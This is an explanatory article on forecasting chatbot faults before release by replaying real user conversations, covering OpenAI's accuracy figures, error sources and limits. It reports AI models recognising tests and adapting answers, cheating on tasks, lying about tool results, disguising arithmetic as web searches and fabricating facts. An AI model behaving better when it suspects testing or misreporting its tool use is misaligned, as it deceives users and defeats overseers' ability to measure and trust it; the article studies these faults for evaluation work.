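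| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript labelled as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | 0.84–76% |

The conventional tests were easy to identify from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

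Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which a model meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For instance, a model might mistake a restriction for a puzzle that the testers want it to solve.

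Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive to being told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment in which the model was given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and cheated in 34% of runs. The figure fell to 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Since the line also hints at what the test is for, the result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's.

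Ivanov quotes an Anthropic report in which researchers suppressed one of a Claude model's internal representations of being tested. The model's misaligned behaviour increased moderately, so ordinary tests had probably made it look somewhat better than it was.

OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). This evaluation awareness seems to be spreading. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from showing almost none to near the level of US models within a few months. On 3 December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discussed the problem in its account of fixed tests, and listed deployment simulation among the company's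 other methods.

Measurements based on what a model writes can be misleading. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many but mentioned them less often.

### Five steps

Deployment simulation avoids most of these clues by using conversations that real people had. It has five steps:

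1. Developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest, including the current model's reply.
2. The unreleased model writes a new reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. Software searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developers fix a grader's instructions for each fault, old or new, and count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast.
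5. If they release the model, they run the same graders on its live replies and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a customer asked a ferry company's chatbot whether dogs could travel, got an answer, and then asked what it would cost. The replay would keep the exchange about dogs and have the new version answer the question about cost. If the company received 2,000 messages a day, it could replay 60,000 from the past month. A new version that wrongly promised a refund once in 1,000 replies would do so about 60 times in the replay, and no customer would see those replies. If the company also replays the messages with the old version, flaws in the replay that affect both versions equally will matter less to the comparison.

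OpenAI's study shows how this works for a fault it calls lying about tools, in which a model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65.0 of every 100,000 live replies. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.4 gave a rate of 198.2. In a replay of 200,000 conversations, that would be about 396 cases, give or take 20 by chance, so chance could not plausibly explain the increase. The researchers then ran the same grader on GPT-5.4's live replies from 12 to 26 March 2026 and found a rate of 206.8.

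The researchers express errors as factors, dividing the larger rate by the smaller. The forecast was off by a factor of 206.8/198.2, or 1.04. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of 3.2. Replay's advantage over that assumption was greatest for this fault.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each made using conversations with earlier models. The study tracked 20 kinds of fault, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate of a fault were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

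Replay did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content that both methods measure, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. When the study added the faults that the hard prompts do not cover, replay's score for large changes was 84%.

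For smaller changes in those nine categories, replay predicted the direction correctly in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts did so in 9, so neither was much better than chance. These errors matter less because a developer can usually tolerate missing a small change.

The rates themselves were harder to forecast. The table shows six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, including some of the best and worst. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

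| Fault | GPT-5.2 live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 live | Forecast off by a factor of | "No change" off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
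| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Replay came closer than "no change" for 11 of the 20 faults. It won for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. For the main test, the researchers scored each forecast with a standard formula in which p is the forecast, r is the live rate, and a lower loss is better:

loss = −[r × ln p + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

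Replay had a slightly higher average loss than "no change", so the study did not support the prediction that replay would do better (p = 0.66).

The formula gives common faults much more weight than rare ones, so a few common faults determine the result. Replay did much worse than "no change" on fabricated facts, but better by almost as much on lying about tools. Its average would have been better than that of "no change" if fabricated facts were excluded, and much worse if lying about tools were excluded. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well replay would do on another model.

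The researchers originally registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The mistake made predicting "no change" look less accurate than it was, and correcting it turned replay's small average advantage into a small disadvantage. They found the mistake after seeing the live results and reported the less favourable figure.

Replay estimated live rates more accurately than the hard prompts did for six of nine faults. The researchers converted scores on hard prompts into live rates by fitting a line for each fault to the results of only three earlier models. That is very little data, and for non-violent wrongdoing the line gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000 when the live rate was 11.4. Replay's overall advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected this comparison too after seeing the results, and they say it should not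 count as confirmation.

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the team registered the set used in the main analysis on 20 April, when people were already using the model. According to the paper's appendix, the team had registered an earlier set before the release and then improved its method. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April, so the later forecasts were still blind. The earlier set did not significantly beat "no change" either.

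### Calculator hacking and the causes of error

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something, so a user might think the answer came from a web page. The fault appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations across these releases.

Replay's best and worst results both involved calculator hacking. When the researchers later ran their automated search on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found the fault, so OpenAI could have found it before users did. But for GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem almost solved when it had become three times as common as with GPT-5.2.

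To find out why forecasts fail, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would reproduce the live rate. Suppose a fault's live rate is 40, but replaying the model's own conversations gives 10. The replay conditions must account for that fourfold error. If replaying the older model's conversations gives 8, the difference between the two sets of conversations adds a factor of 1.25, for a fivefold error in total. If it gives 20 instead, the two errors partly cancel, and the forecast is off by only a factor of two even though the replay conditions cause a fourfold error.

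For the worst forecasts, including calculator hacking, most of the error came from the conditions of the replay. Under perfect replay conditions, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the live service. They have since fixed this, but have not yet published forecasts for a later ChatGPT model that would show whether the fix worked.

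The choice of conversations also matters, because fault rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods and now think using only the most recent ones would have been better, but this is hard to confirm because ChatGPT's instructions changed during those periods.

### What replay misses

Replay can't measure very rare faults. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous fault occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it. Developers could replay more of the conversations in which a fault is likely and then correct for the oversampling, but they would have to know which conversations those are. They still need people and models to attack the chatbot deliberately.

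After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers searched about 700,000 live conversations and found no new kind of misalignment. They assumed that the search would find any fault that occurred at least ten times. A fault with a true rate of one in 35,000 would be expected to occur 20 times, and the chance of it occurring fewer than ten times would be about 0.5%. With up to ten such faults, the chance of missing at least one could reach 5%. But these figures depend on the assumption, and the main evidence for it is that the search found calculator hacking, a fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about.

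OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts also leave out a lot of traffic. They exclude temporary chats, conversations with attached files, employees, business customers on the Enterprise plan, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. Companies that rent the model to build their own products are excluded too, so if the ferry company rented GPT-5.4, it would have to replay its own conversations to forecast how the model would behave with its customers.

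Conversations are harder to replay when the chatbot uses tools. For example, a customer may have written last month, "Cancel my Sunday crossing." That booking no longer exists, so the new model can't cancel it as the old one did. Giving the new model access to current bookings could lead it to cancel another customer's crossing.

OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The imitating model had access to the tool responses from the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. The researchers then asked a third model to tell the real ending of a task from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these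 resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The improvement is impressive, but the imitator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, and a better model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The original tool responses also help less when the new model's approach is very different from the old one's. For example, if the new model searches for a file that the old model never opened, the imitator has no recorded response to copy.

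Users may adapt to a new model, and replay can't capture this. If the new model is better at medical questions, more people will ask them, and last month's conversations will contain too few. Replay also tests only one reply at a time, so the new model inherits everything the old one wrote earlier in the conversation. Bing Chat's long arguments with users in 2023 depended on its own earlier replies. If Microsoft had replayed a calmer chatbot's conversations, Bing Chat would have been answering message 15 of a calm conversation and might have answered it well. The OpenAI researchers tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates, but they describe those experiments as preliminary, and the GPT-5 models may not have had a fault of this kind.

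### Chatbots that go on learning

A forecast applies to the model version that wrote the replies. Developers who retrain a model in batches can replay conversations through each new version before releasing it. Checking the forecast takes longer. For GPT-5.4, it took two weeks of live conversations. A company that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor did, would release dozens more in that time. It could still forecast each version's faults, but it would have to check the forecasts for many versions together.

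If a chatbot keeps learning from conversations after launch, a replay before launch estimates its fault rates only until learning changes the model. Developers could also replay the learning by feeding the chatbot a month of old conversations in order, letting it update after each one, and then counting its faults. This would give some idea of how ordinary messages change it. But the users' ratings and next messages were responses to the old chatbot. If the new one insults a user who thanked the old one, the record still contains the thanks, and the new chatbot would learn from it as if the user had praised the insult. Developers would need simulated users to react to the new chatbot's replies.

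Hostile users' behaviour is even harder to predict by replay, because recorded attacks show only what worked on an earlier chatbot. Replay would also have missed Tay's "repeat after me" command if nobody in the recorded conversations had used it.

Replay can measure learning that has already happened. The operator could save a copy of the model every night, along with any notes it has stored about users, and run the same past conversations through each copy. If the grader and the rest of the software stay the same, a lasting rise in faults must come from what the chatbot has learned, and the operator can tell which copy to restore by comparing the results.

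### Replaying public conversations

The best conversations for replay are private, and companies usually cannot share them with outside researchers, as OpenAI acknowledges. This makes forecasts hardest to check for the people with the most reason to doubt them. The researchers therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations.

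The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of the three models. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is useful for spotting a large difference but too low to settle a close comparison.

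Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, which makes some faults hard to detect. A fabricated fact, for example, counts as a fault only if the reasoning shows that the model had information contradicting its answer. Without the reasoning, the average error for misalignment faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The sample size also limits what outsiders can learn about rare faults. GPT-5.4's live rate for unsafe help with self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000, so a replay of 100,000 conversations would contain about four cases if the rate were the same, and could easily contain two or six. No one knows either how well WildChat works for other companies' models. Its conversations came from ChatGPT users, whose requests may differ from those of Claude or Gemini users, and it contains little of the work people now give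 to agents.

A newer public collection would help with some of this, as would giving outside researchers access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which the research organisation's staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well its internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). If they can also compare OpenAI's forecasts with the live results, the public will not have to rely only on the company's account of the forecasts' accuracy.
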